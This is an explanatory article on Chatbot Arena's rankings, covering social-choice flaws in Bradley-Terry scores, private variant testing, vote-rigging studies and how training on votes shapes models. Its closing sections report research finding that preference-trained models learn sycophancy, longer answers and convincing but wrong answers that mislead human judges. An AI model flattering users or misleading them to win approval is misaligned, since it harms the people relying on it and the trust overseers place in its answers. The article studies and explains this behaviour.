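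Hollender and Kraiczy proved that Pareto optimality can still fail with more flexible reward functions, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer. They also showed that it holds for linear rewards in an idealized case, where the comparisons cover all directions evenly and the differences between answers are equally large, although pairwise majority consistency can still fail there.

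Ge and colleagues propose changing the rule instead. Their method fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers only the options that a linear function can put there without overruling a unanimous preference, and chooses the one that beats the most others by a majority. The method satisfies both axioms if a linear function can produce each voter's ranking. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop this assumption and calculate how far the scores must depart from a linear function to satisfy the axioms. On a dataset of real preferences, the linear part of their solution violated unanimous and majority preferences about 16% less often than an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit.

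The theorems show that these failures can happen, but not how often they do. Hollender and Kraiczy acknowledge that unanimity is rare in a large crowd. They consider Pareto optimality more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, that a developer uses to judge each answer. The failures involving majorities and clones matter more for Arena's public ranking.

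### Two electorates with the same votes

Some disagreements do not show up in the totals for each pair. Haghtalab and colleagues illustrate this with six models, A to F, and two imaginary electorates.

In a divided electorate, 60% of users rank six models from A down to F, and the other 40% rank them from F down to A. Each model therefore beats every model later in the alphabet by 60 to 40. A Bradley-Terry fit reproduces the majority's order, with A about 120 points above F. Users in the majority who try the top three models will find their favourite, but users in the minority will find only the three they like least.

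The mixed electorate consists of ten equal groups with these rankings:

ABCFDE, CBDFEA, CDAFBE, AEBFDC, BEDFAC, ADEFCB, ADEFBC, BCEFAD, BCEFDA, ACDFEB

Here too, each model beats every later one by exactly 60 to 40, so the fit returns the same scores. But half the users like A best, 30% prefer B and 20% prefer C, so everyone's favourite is in the top three. F is fourth on every list.

The two electorates produce identical pairwise totals, so no formula for combining those totals can tell them apart. Arena would need several votes from the same person. If it asked each user to compare F with A, B and C, 40% of the divided electorate would choose F all three times, and nobody in the mixed electorate would. The July 2025 release has no voter identifiers, so outsiders can't look for this pattern in it.

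### Making room for a large minority

Haghtalab and colleagues want a single ranking whose top places serve every large group. They borrow a test from research on electing committees, called local stability. The top k models pass if, for each model outside the top k, at most 1/k of users prefer it to all k. The idea is that a group large enough to fill one of the k places should not be left preferring the same outside model to every model in the top k.

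For a top three, the limit is a third of users. In the divided electorate, 40% prefer F to A, B and C, so the top three fails. The top two passes because its limit is 50%. Moving F to third place would make the whole ranking pass, since every user's favourite would then be in the top three.

Their algorithm chooses a group of models in several rounds:

1. It samples users and asks them to compare models. From their answers, it calculates a lottery over small sets of models that gives these users a fair chance of a model they like.
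2. It picks the set from the lottery that leaves the fewest users poorly served. A user counts as well served if their favourite model in the set is at least as good, to them, as their favourite in a reasonable share of the lottery's other sets.
3. It repeats the process with the users who are still poorly served, choosing a set about half as large each time.

To build a ranking, the researchers run the algorithm for groups of one, two, four, eight and more models, and list the new models from each group in turn. They also try a simpler version that adds one model at a time.

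The proven guarantee is weak. For a group of k models, it limits the share of users who would prefer the same outsider to roughly 16/k, instead of 1/k. For a top ten, that limit is about 160%, so it has no effect. The guarantee for the full ranking is about four times looser.

The algorithm did much better in simulations. Haghtalab and colleagues took the 20 highest-rated models in Arena's July 2025 release and ranked them separately in each of the 20 largest prompt categories. They then created imaginary users whose rankings varied around the ranking for one category. When the users stayed close to their category's ranking, the Bradley-Terry top four and top five both failed the test. With moderate variation only the top five failed, and with large variation neither did. The new methods passed in every case.

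A failed top five means that more than a fifth of the simulated users preferred one excluded model to all five. Real users may not, because the simulation assumes that each person always has the tastes of one prompt category, while a real person may ask for code in the morning and a poem in the evening. It also treats every difference between the category rankings as a difference in taste, although some are noise from having few votes.

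Using the algorithm on Arena would also require collecting votes differently. Each user would have to answer a series of comparisons that grows with the length of the list, and Arena would have to choose the pairs based on earlier answers. In the 2024 log, all but the most active 1% of voters averaged about 2.5 votes each.

### A lottery instead of an order

Another approach replaces the ranking with a lottery. A maximal lottery assigns each model a probability, chosen so that a model drawn with these probabilities wins at least half the time, on average, against any opponent. If three models beat each other in a circle by equal margins, each gets a probability of one third. If one model beats every other by a majority, it gets a probability of one. In the example with X, Y and Z, the lottery always chooses X, whether or not Z is included.

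Mathematicians have known since the 1960s that such a lottery always exists, and a computer can find it quickly. But a small change in the mix of voters can greatly change the result. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two language groups. Suppose English speakers prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 1 to model 3, each by 80 to 20. Spanish speakers agree except that they prefer model 3 to model 1 by 80 to 20. If 51% of the voters speak English, model 1 beats model 2 easily and model 3 narrowly, so it gets all the probability. If 49% do, models 1 and 3 get 49.5% each and model 2 gets the remaining 1%.

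The change does little harm to the average user, because models 1 and 3 are nearly tied at that point. Spanish speakers have more reason to complain about a lottery that always chooses model 1. A maximal lottery also uses only the pairwise totals, so it always chooses A in both six-model electorates.

Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose a robust lottery, which needs separate vote data for each group. It chooses the probabilities that give the best result under the least favourable mix of groups. The researchers set how far the mix may shift from the one in the data. The result is the ordinary maximal lottery if they allow no shift, while setting no limit protects the worst-served group, however small.

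In the divided electorate, the fully robust lottery picks A half the time and F half the time. If it always picked A, the minority would prefer F every time, and the lottery's win rate against F in that group would be zero. With the even split, the lottery has a 25% win rate within each group against that group's favourite, counting a model's match against itself as half a win.

Khalaf and colleagues grouped Arena votes by the language of the prompt. The ordinary lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the fully robust version divided the probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes kept out of the calculation, the robust version raised the win rate in the worst-served groups and lowered it modestly in the best-served ones. They found the same pattern in HUMAINE, Prolific's survey of paid participants, when they grouped people by ethnicity.

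One measure of disagreement is how often two language groups, drawn at random and weighted by size, prefer opposite models. For the five most disputed pairs of models on Arena, this happened 42% to 47% of the time, usually because English prompts gave a different result from prompts in languages such as Chinese, Polish or Russian. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, did much better against the thinking version of Claude Opus 4 in other languages than in English.

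These five pairs are the extreme cases, so the figures don't describe a typical pair. Some reversals may also be due to chance, because some languages have few votes. The test on held-out votes is better evidence that the groups really differ, since a lottery fitted to chance differences would probably not help those groups on new votes.

A robust lottery is most useful to a company that can offer several models. For example, the company can set a budget and get the best mix of models within it. Someone choosing a single subscription gets only an unranked shortlist. The lottery also protects only the groups that someone has defined, whereas local stability protects any large group with a shared preference.

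### The case for a single ranking

A single ranking is easy to read, and anyone can see whether a new model has moved up. It also makes much better use of limited data than a method that needs a separate result for every pair. The July 2025 votes analysed in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* cover 52 models, or 1,326 pairs. The roughly 89,000 decisive votes average about 67 per pair, which leaves a margin of error of 12 percentage points on a typical pair's result. Each model has about 3,400 decisive votes, so the margin on its average win rate is only 1.7 points. Khalaf and colleagues have to treat models that never met as tied, while Bradley-Terry can estimate the result from their battles with other models.

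Simple models can also predict better than more realistic ones when data are scarce. According to *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, a complicated model may describe the players more faithfully, but it needs many games to estimate how they differ, and until then its errors hurt predictions more than the simple model's false assumptions do. Most chatbots on Arena have thousands of votes, so this applies mainly to new chatbots, narrow categories and small language groups.

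The choice of rule may hardly matter when models differ widely. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) applied two majority-based rules to early Arena votes on 20 models. One was the Copeland rule, which counts how many opponents a model beats by a majority, and the other ranked the models by repeatedly calculating a maximal lottery. The two rules ordered only 5 of the 190 pairs of models differently, and their top six were identical. Each of the top five, led by GPT-4 and then Claude 1, beat every model ranked below it. However, neither rule is the Borda count, and the gap between GPT-4 and the weakest open models of 2023 was far larger than the gaps at the top of the list today.

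The objection to a single ranking is stronger if real users form stable blocs like those in the divided electorate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that averaging can dilute the strong preferences of a large group and erase rare but important ones. But Prolific found that a person's background and past judgments barely help predict their choices, which suggests that such blocs are weak. If most disagreement varies from one prompt to the next, real users are closer to the mixed electorate, and a short list of popular models will suit most people. Language is the most likely exception, and separate rankings by language already help with that.

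A rough order is enough for someone who wants three or four good models to try. First place is harder to determine, because the top two models may be close and their order may depend on their results against weaker models. A buyer choosing between those two would learn more from their direct battles, in which most voters may prefer the second-place model.

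## Private testing, unequal data and organised voting

Scores near the top of Arena are so close that a model can gain several places without improving. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, note that the first-ranked model had a 58% win rate against the 20th, which equals a lead of 56 points, or about three per place. Providers can gain a few points by how they test and enter their models, and voters can move scores by coordinating their votes.

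### Twenty-seven versions before one release

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed criticism of how Arena treats providers. It examines 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers, from January 2024 to April 2025, and concludes that Arena's practices favoured a few large companies.

They complained mainly about private variants, the unreleased versions of a model that a provider tests under code names. Arena tells the provider each variant's score, so the provider can release the best one and withdraw the others without publishing their scores. In a sample of about 5,800 battles from January to March 2025, the researchers found 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. Google had 10, the start-up Reka had one, and academic labs had none. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that interpret images.

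Singh and colleagues also point to how quickly the lead changed hands. Google took first place on 14 November 2024, lost it to OpenAI on 20 November and regained it the next day with a new version. They think this is unlikely unless Google was already testing several versions in parallel.

Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena. They disclose this and say they began investigating after noticing that a Cohere model appeared in fewer battles than models from the large companies.

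### The best of ten identical entries

Suppose a provider enters ten identical copies of a model whose true rating is 1200. Each copy's score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is typical after about 1,000 votes. The best of the ten will score about 1215 on average. If the provider publishes only that score, the model gains about five places through luck.

| Identical entries | Average advantage of the best one |
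|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

The first few entries bring most of the advantage, which shrinks as votes accumulate.

Real variants usually differ, so choosing the best one also brings a real improvement. If the variants' true ratings also have a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten will appear to be about 22 points above the average variant. About 11 of those points are luck, which new votes will remove, and the other 11 reflect voters' actual preference for that model.

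Singh and colleagues simulated this kind of selection and reported a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in their summary, but about 50 points for 20 variants in their main text. These figures can't describe the same simulation, because extra variants can only raise the expected best score. Both also require the variants' scores to vary far more than they would from random error after 1,000 votes, with standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points respectively.

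Arena objected that the original graph came from bell curves with an arbitrarily chosen spread, not from Arena's data. This is a good objection because the best of ten draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen spread determines how far above the mean the best score appears.

### Two tests on the live leaderboard

Singh and colleagues also ran two real tests. In March 2025, they entered two copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were identical. They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's own evaluations.

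| Entries | Higher score | Lower score | Models ranked between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1069 (±19/23) | 1052 (±21/22) | 4 |
| Two versions of Aya-Vision-32B | 1097 (±29/25) | 1059 (±18/23) | 9 |

In its reply, Arena gives slightly different scores for the identical copies, 1069 (±27) and 1054 (±18/22), and points out that their intervals overlap. Where two numbers follow a ± sign, they are the margins of error on either side of the score. Arena also complains that the researchers left out the intervals, which their paper now includes.

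Arena is right that the first result is ordinary noise. With margins this wide, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But that supports the criticism, because a provider with two identical entries can publish the higher-scoring one and gain several places. An interval describes the uncertainty of a single score and doesn't account for a provider choosing the best of several.

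The 38-point gap in the second test is harder to explain by chance, but Singh and colleagues describe the two scores as "extreme ends", so the gap may overstate the real difference. If the difference is real, the test helped identify the version that voters preferred, which is a legitimate use of private testing.

### How long the advantage lasts

Arena's main defence is that the bias disappears as new people vote. It calculated an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is plausible, because if 35% of battles are ties, a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the best of 50 identical variants would score about 11 points too high. But where models are three points apart, 11 points can move a model up three or four places.

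As new votes arrive, the bias shrinks in proportion to the test votes' share of the total. An advantage of 15 points from 1,000 test votes falls to 7.5 after 1,000 new votes, and to 1.5 after 9,000. Leaving out the test votes would remove the bias immediately, as Hays and colleagues point out. Arena is therefore right that luck in private testing can't keep a model high in the ranking for long. But a company that advertises its score on launch day can benefit before the new votes arrive.

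The programmer Simon Willison was not surprised that companies choosing among dozens of test models ended up at the top. Choosing this way can change the order of the leading models. But luck among 27 identical variants adds only about 20 points, and only temporarily, so it can't explain why the large companies' models are generally far ahead of weaker ones.

### Was private testing secret?

Singh and colleagues call private testing an unstated policy. Arena replied that its rules had been public since 1 March 2024. The policy LMSYS (2024) published did allow anonymous tests of unreleased models. Providers could withdraw a model. If they didn't, they received its rating privately, along with up to 20% of the votes.

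However, Arena also promised that a future version of its rules would "explicitly state" that every provider may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing rules had not made this clear. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* contains such a statement. The practice of private testing was therefore publicly disclosed, but a small lab could easily have missed the chance to test ten versions at once.

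Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said any provider could test as many variants as the system could handle, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. But this comparison leaves out Meta, for which Singh and colleagues counted 43. Cohere had also submitted four of its variants specifically for the researchers' experiments. The evidence shows that providers used private testing very unequally, but not that Arena refused anyone.

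### Unequal numbers of battles

A model that appears in more battles gets a more precise score, and its provider sees more of the public's prompts. Singh and colleagues measured this exposure as the highest share of battles that any of a provider's models reached in a single day. It was 34% for Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka.

These figures probably exaggerate the usual differences. The researchers' sample of 5,800 battles averages only about 65 a day over three months. A model with a constant 10% chance of appearing would still be in nearly 20% of the sampled battles on its luckiest day. Providers with many models also have more chances of an unusually high figure, which is the same best-of-N effect that inflates the scores of private variants.

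Arena acknowledges the inequality, saying that it shows the best models more often. Singh and colleagues want it to switch to the sampling rule that Arena's own researchers proposed in 2024.

Singh and colleagues estimated each provider's share of the data from its share of battles. OpenAI had 20.4% and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, whose parameters are public, had 29.7% between them, and another 41 fully open-source models had 8.9%.

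Arena accused the researchers of undercounting open models, and put these models' share of the data at 40.9%. The paper's two categories of open models add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree. Proprietary models made up about half of the list but received 61.4% of the data, or roughly 1.7 times as much per model as open ones. Some of this difference arises because Arena shows stronger models more often.

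The differences in access to prompts can be larger. A company that runs its own model receives every prompt that Arena sends to it. If another company hosts the model, its developer may have to rely on public data or ask Arena for a 20% sample. Private variants also bring in more prompts. Cohere collected 5.9% of the prompts with one variant and 19.4% with three.

Providers can use these prompts to train their models or to anticipate what visitors will ask next. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January.

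### Retired models

By April 2025, Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, but its public code listed only 47 as retired. Arena had retired 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight ones and 89% of fully open-source ones. These differences are fairly small, so the lack of notice is a stronger complaint than bias against open models.

The rules were also hard to check. Arena could retire a model after 3,000 votes if its series had two newer models "and/or" more than three providers offered better models at the same or a lower price. Singh and colleagues point out that many models were free to use on Arena, so it was unclear how the price condition applied.

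Retiring a model can distort the ranking if people's prompts change afterwards. Singh and colleagues showed this by simulating four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. The simulation began mostly with the first task and moved gradually to the second. When D retired halfway through, B kept its early wins against D and avoided most of the later losses. B and C ended up ranked too high, and A and D too low.

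The simulation shows that model retirement can change the ranking, but its win rates are too extreme to show how much retirement affects Arena. Arena's prompts have changed more gradually. For example, the share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that was particularly good in those languages but retired early may therefore have too low a score today.

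### What Arena changed

Arena still lets providers test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw models before release. It now publishes a list of retired models and marks scores from anonymous tests as preliminary.

Arena told Singh and colleagues in its reply that it planned to use such a label only when a provider tested more than ten models in parallel, and to remove it after 2,000 new votes. The current rule covers every model with an anonymous test but doesn't specify how many new votes are enough to remove the label. It also doesn't require Arena to discard the test votes, so a small part of the bias may remain after the label disappears.

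Arena's rules also bar providers from stopping the test of a public model once it has begun. If Arena publishes a model's score before its official release, the provider must confirm in writing that the released model will be identical to the one tested. This requirement addresses the problem with Llama 4, whose Arena entry differed from the public version.

Arena has not adopted the researchers' proposals to publish every private score and to limit each provider to about three private variants at a time. Publishing the scores would be especially useful because readers could then see whether a new model's score was the only one or the best of twenty. The "preliminary" label indicates that a score may change, but not how many scores it was chosen from.

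### Copies that stay on the list

A provider can get the same advantage in public by releasing several near-copies of a model. If ten providers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%.

Hays and colleagues proved that, with enough models and votes, adding a copy always helps a provider whose model has a real chance of winning but is not certain to win. They assumed that all voters follow the Bradley-Terry model, so the effect comes entirely from random error. When voters disagree, copies can affect a ranking even without random error.

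They then ran simulations with Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026, treating those scores as the models' true strengths. In some cases, when they added one copy of a model, the higher-ranked of the two placed at least seven places above where the original had ranked alone. The gains were larger in the coding, expert and multi-turn rankings, where each pair of models had 30 votes or fewer on average. Models gained most when several others had nearly the same score.

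Hays and colleagues propose a remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each provider ranks its own models in advance, and Arena then lowers scores where necessary so that no model scores higher than one its provider ranked above it. Suppose the provider of the two identical Aya models had ranked copy A above copy B. If A scored 1052 and B scored 1069, both would get 1052. If A scored 1069 and B scored 1052, both would keep their scores. Because the provider can't know in advance which copy will be lucky, its best score is no higher on average than with a single entry.

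The method works well if providers rank their models correctly, but they may have reasons not to. For example, a provider might have a slightly better proprietary model but care more about leading the ranking of open models. It could then rank its open model first so that an unlucky score for the proprietary model doesn't hurt the open one. Arena could reduce this problem by ignoring a provider's ranking when the votes clearly separate the models, or by applying the correction separately within each leaderboard.

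### Who pays for the rankings

Arena earns money from the companies it ranks. In September 2025, it began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses based on users' feedback. Its annualized revenue rose from $30 million around January 2026 to $100 million in June, according to IT之家. Arena's chief executive acknowledges, Constantin reports, that this income depends on how much customers use the service and is not recurring.

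The company's valuation has also risen quickly. Cooley's *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026) lists Felicis and UC Investments as the lead investors in January, when the company was valued at $1.7 billion. In October, Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led a $200 million investment at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Andreessen Horowitz invested both times.

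Arena has a conflict of interest because the companies it ranks also fund it, as TechCrunch pointed out in its headline *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*. A customer unhappy with its rank could spend less on evaluations, and Arena decides how often models appear, how many private tests it can handle and when to retire a model. Arena describes its position as "structural neutrality", and when it announced the October investment, it said the world needed a neutral third party to test AI in real use.

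No public evidence shows that a payment has changed a model's score. Singh and colleagues examined a period before AI Evaluations existed, so revenue from that service can't explain the practices they criticized. Arena also has a financial reason to protect its reputation, since few companies would pay for evaluations that nobody trusted. But outsiders can't verify its neutrality from the ranking code and a fraction of the votes, because neither contains the private scores or the reasons for Arena's decisions about individual providers.

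### How many votes it takes

People can also try to raise a model's rank by voting for it regardless of its answers. If a model has won half of 10,000 decisive votes against equally strong opponents, an extra 100 wins would raise its score by 3.4 points, or about one place near the top. An extra 1,000 would raise it by 32 points.

Arena's random pairing makes such votes harder to collect. If 300 models appeared equally often, someone would need about 15,000 battles to meet a particular model 100 times. They would also have to recognize it while its name was hidden. But they can also help the model by voting against a close rival in other battles, which lowers the rival's score.

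Two studies from January 2025 tested such attacks on past votes. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Yangsibo Huang, Milad Nasr and colleagues, including members of Arena's team, found in an offline simulation that roughly 1,000 votes could change the ranking. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Rui Min and colleagues raised models' ranks by adding only hundreds of new votes to about 1.7 million past ones. At the time, Arena said it knew of no such attack.

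Fleisig and colleagues later tested larger attacks on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. They added up to 10,000 strategic votes, equal to about 10% of the total. The most successful attack raised a model by 20 places, and 23 of the models could gain more than ten places. A simpler method raised models by at most 15 places but brought more of them into the top five. Moving a model two or three places often took less than 2% of the votes.

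Hundreds of votes were enough in one study and thousands in another, partly because the studies aimed for different gains in rank. Passing a rival that is a fraction of a point ahead is easy, but gaining 15 places usually means closing a large gap in score. Fleisig and colleagues found that models just below a cluster of close rivals were the easiest to move.

### Honest votes on chosen prompts

A group can raise a model's rank without voting dishonestly by asking mostly about subjects the model handles best. Fleisig and colleagues simulated this by adding battles in each model's best language. Some models' ranks began to change after only 500 added battles, about 0.5% of the total. The largest gain was 15 places, which Reka Core made with Hungarian prompts (33rd to 18th) and Llama 3.1 8B made with Croatian ones (38th to 23rd).

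These simulations probably overstate the effect. The researchers picked each model's best language out of about 40, and a language needed only 20 battles to qualify, so a model could look strong in a language by luck. They then added copies of the same battles, which repeated any lucky results instead of testing them with new votes.

A second test, which is less vulnerable to this problem, grouped prompts by broad traits, such as whether they involved mathematics, creativity or specialist knowledge. It still produced gains of up to 14 places. The broad groups also make the attack harder to detect, because a surge in mathematics questions looks much less suspicious than a surge in Hungarian ones.

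### Adding other models

Fleisig and colleagues also tested whether adding copies of existing models would help a competitor. This can work because a model's fitted rating, like its score in a Borda count, rises with its average result against all the models on the list. If model A beats C more easily than A's rivals do, extra copies of C raise A relative to those rivals.

Adding ten copies of the most helpful model raised one model from 19th place to fourth, but most gains were between one and seven places. Combining added copies with chosen prompts raised one model by as much as 45 places, but only nine models gained more than ten. The combined test did not include strategic votes, which might increase the effect further.

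An outsider would find it difficult to manipulate Arena's ranking by adding weak or similar models, because Arena lists only generally available models from their original developers. A provider could still enter several such versions of its own model. Fleisig and colleagues found that existing model families moved some competitors by one to four places, although removing the same number of random battles produced part of this shift. Ordinary releases can therefore affect the ranking even when no provider intends to manipulate it.

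### Defences

Arena's defences against organised voting include bot detection, limits on how quickly people can vote, and checks for unusual voting patterns. Huang, Nasr and colleagues also recommend logins and tests that distinguish people from bots, which make it more expensive to use many fake voters. Fleisig and colleagues suggest looking for voters whose choices consistently help one model, and stopping people from viewing many battles without voting. An attack spread across many people would still be hard to detect.

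A leaderboard's size also gives it some protection. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of votes or prompts an attack needs grows roughly in proportion to the number already collected. Arena's text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so an attack that needed 10% of that number would take at least 500,000. Arena's smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and search, are much easier targets. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not try their attacks on the live site, so their results don't show how well Arena's existing defences would work.

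Fleisig and colleagues propose protecting the ranking from added copies by giving less weight to wins by models with poor overall records. The weight is 1 for the top model, one half for the second, one third for the third, and so on. This reduced the largest gain from added copies from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. The change therefore limits extreme cases without making the ranking more stable overall.

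Arena needs a different defence against chosen prompts, because the votes themselves are honest. It could group prompts by language or subject and give each group a fixed weight, so that a sudden rise in Hungarian prompts would not increase their influence. But if the weights were equal, each vote in a language with 200 votes would have 250 times the influence of a vote in a language with 50,000. Someone could then change the ranking with far fewer votes by concentrating on the smallest groups. Weighting each group by its usual share of prompts would avoid this.

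## How leaderboard votes have shaped model training

Defences against organised voting don't affect a provider that trains its model to win honest votes. A provider can let voters influence a model by releasing whichever version they prefer, fine-tuning a model (training it further) on the prompts they enter, or using their votes to train a reward model.

Choosing among versions changes models the least, because the provider has already built the winner. Singh and colleagues describe companies that finish development with several candidates, each better at different tasks. A company may then release one because it has a clear lead on a leaderboard like Arena's. Each choice brings only a modest real improvement, but the gains could add up over several releases if the company builds each new model from the last winner.

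### Fine-tuning on Arena data

Arena users' prompts follow patterns that model providers can study. One public set of 33,000 conversations includes dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mention Chaucer. Many prompts also repeat. When Singh and colleagues removed exact and near-duplicates from 197,217 single-message conversations that Cohere had received from Arena, they lost about 20% of the prompts in an average month. Besides training on these prompts directly, a company can use them to decide how much mathematics or code to include in its training data, or to write similar examples.

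To measure how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a Cohere base model with 7 billion parameters. Each copy trained on about 166,000 examples, in 1,300 steps of 128. All three used the same settings, but the share of examples from Arena battles was 0%, 30% or 70%. The remaining examples came from Cohere's own collection, which covers instruction following, multilingual tasks, mathematics and code.

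Singh and colleagues tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts that Arena's researchers had selected from visitors' requests. A language model, rather than human voters, compares each answer with one from a fixed opponent. Here the judge was GPT-4o and the opponent was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects.

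| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Equivalent rating gap to Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | −205 points | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | −51 points | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | −1 point | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, rising by 26 percentage points. Chance can't explain a rise that large, since the margin of error with 500 prompts is about four points. Three-quarters of the gain in rating points came with the first 30% of Arena data.

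Singh and colleagues conclude from the flat MMLU scores that the gains are specific to Arena. This is plausible, but a multiple-choice exam is a poor test of it. A model can learn to write much clearer explanations without learning new facts, and MMLU would not measure that improvement. Open-ended prompts from outside Arena would have been a better comparison.

In its 2025 reply to the paper, Arena objected that ArenaHard is a static test with 500 items, an AI judge and no human labels, so the result isn't reliable evidence about the live leaderboard. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But a high correlation among existing models doesn't guarantee that a model fine-tuned on similar prompts will gain as much with human voters. The judge's preferences may also differ from those of human voters. In September 2026, Arena reported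 that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. If the Arena examples made the Cohere model write more like GPT-4o, the judge might have favoured it for that reason.

Arena is therefore right that the experiment doesn't predict a live score. But the experiment does show that a modest amount of Arena data can greatly improve how an AI judge rates a small model's answers to prompts like those Arena's visitors write. The researchers tried only three mixtures and didn't tune the settings, so a company that optimized the process could probably gain more.

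### From votes to a reward

Fine-tuning of this kind teaches a model to imitate example answers. A reward model makes fuller use of the votes because it also learns from the answers that people rejected. For each vote, it gives a score r to the chosen answer and another to the rejected one. Training then adjusts the reward model to reduce

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where σ (the Greek letter sigma) stands for the logistic curve, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which converts a difference in scores into a probability. If the chosen answer scores one unit higher, the reward model gave the voter's choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If the chosen answer scores one unit lower, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31.

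This is the Bradley-Terry model with answers as the competitors instead of chat models. If each answer has strength e^r, then

P(chosen beats rejected) = e^r(chosen) / (e^r(chosen) + e^r(rejected)) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Arena looks for the ratings that maximize the product of such probabilities over all battles. Minimizing the total loss over all votes leads to the same kind of fit, because the logarithm turns the product into a sum and the minus sign turns the maximum into a minimum. As in Elo's rule, the size of each correction is proportional to 1 minus the predicted probability, which is S − E for a win. A difference of one unit in reward equals 174 points on Arena's scale.

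Arena can give every chat model its own rating because each has thousands of votes. Most answers appear in only one battle, and if each answer were rated separately, one that won its only battle would have an infinite score. The reward model therefore calculates r from the text of the prompt and the answer, which lets one vote affect the scores of many similar answers. The loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so adding ten to the score of every answer to a prompt about inflation would leave it unchanged.

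When developers train the chat model to earn higher scores from the reward model, most penalise it for moving away from its original behaviour, because those scores become unreliable for answers unlike the ones people have compared.

Voter bias does more damage in training than on a leaderboard. LMSYS estimated in 2024 that an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival has an advantage of about 43 rating points. A reward model that learned the same preference would add about 0.25 to the score of every such answer. Training would then push the chat model to write longer answers to every prompt, even when a short one is better.

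### Experiments on length, flattery and confident errors

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Prasann Singhal and colleagues tested the effect on length and found that longer answers accounted for much of the increase in reward during training. When they replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded only length, the resulting chat model still showed most of the improvement from ordinary preference training. This is strong evidence about length because the rule rewarded nothing else.

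Flattery by a chatbot is usually called sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's stated views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Using a reward model to select or train for better answers increased some forms of sycophancy but not others.

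People may like flattery even when it has bad effects on them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues report experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict with a chatbot that took their side. These participants became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated the flattering answers as better. The study tested people's reactions rather than training, but it shows what a reward model could learn from preference data on personal advice.

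Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested confident errors most directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for preference training, and gave participants 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether each answer was right. The training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The rate at which participants accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming tasks. Most visitors to Arena probably spend less time on a vote than these participants had for each answer.

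These experiments show that preference training can cause all three problems, but not how serious the problems are in released models, because companies combine several rewards. OpenAI, for example, also rewards answers for being correct and safe. A reward for correct answers can counteract a preference for convincing ones, at least in subjects where a computer can check the answer.

### Training on votes and the live leaderboard

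Arena has since tested training on its own votes, though for image generators. In October 2026, it described a method that combines two rewards, one based on 5 million votes on pairs of images and the other on explicit criteria. Training with this method moved FLUX.2-dev to second place on the live text-to-image leaderboard. Ideogram 4, another generator trained this way, passed every publicly listed open-source model.

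This is the most direct evidence that training on Arena votes raises a model's rank on Arena, and it avoids the main objection to the ArenaHard experiment because people judged the results. But the explicit criteria also contributed, so the votes may account for only part of the gain. The result for pictures also doesn't show how large the gain would be for text. Voters can usually see at a glance whether a picture matches the request, but they may be unable to detect errors in an answer about tax law.

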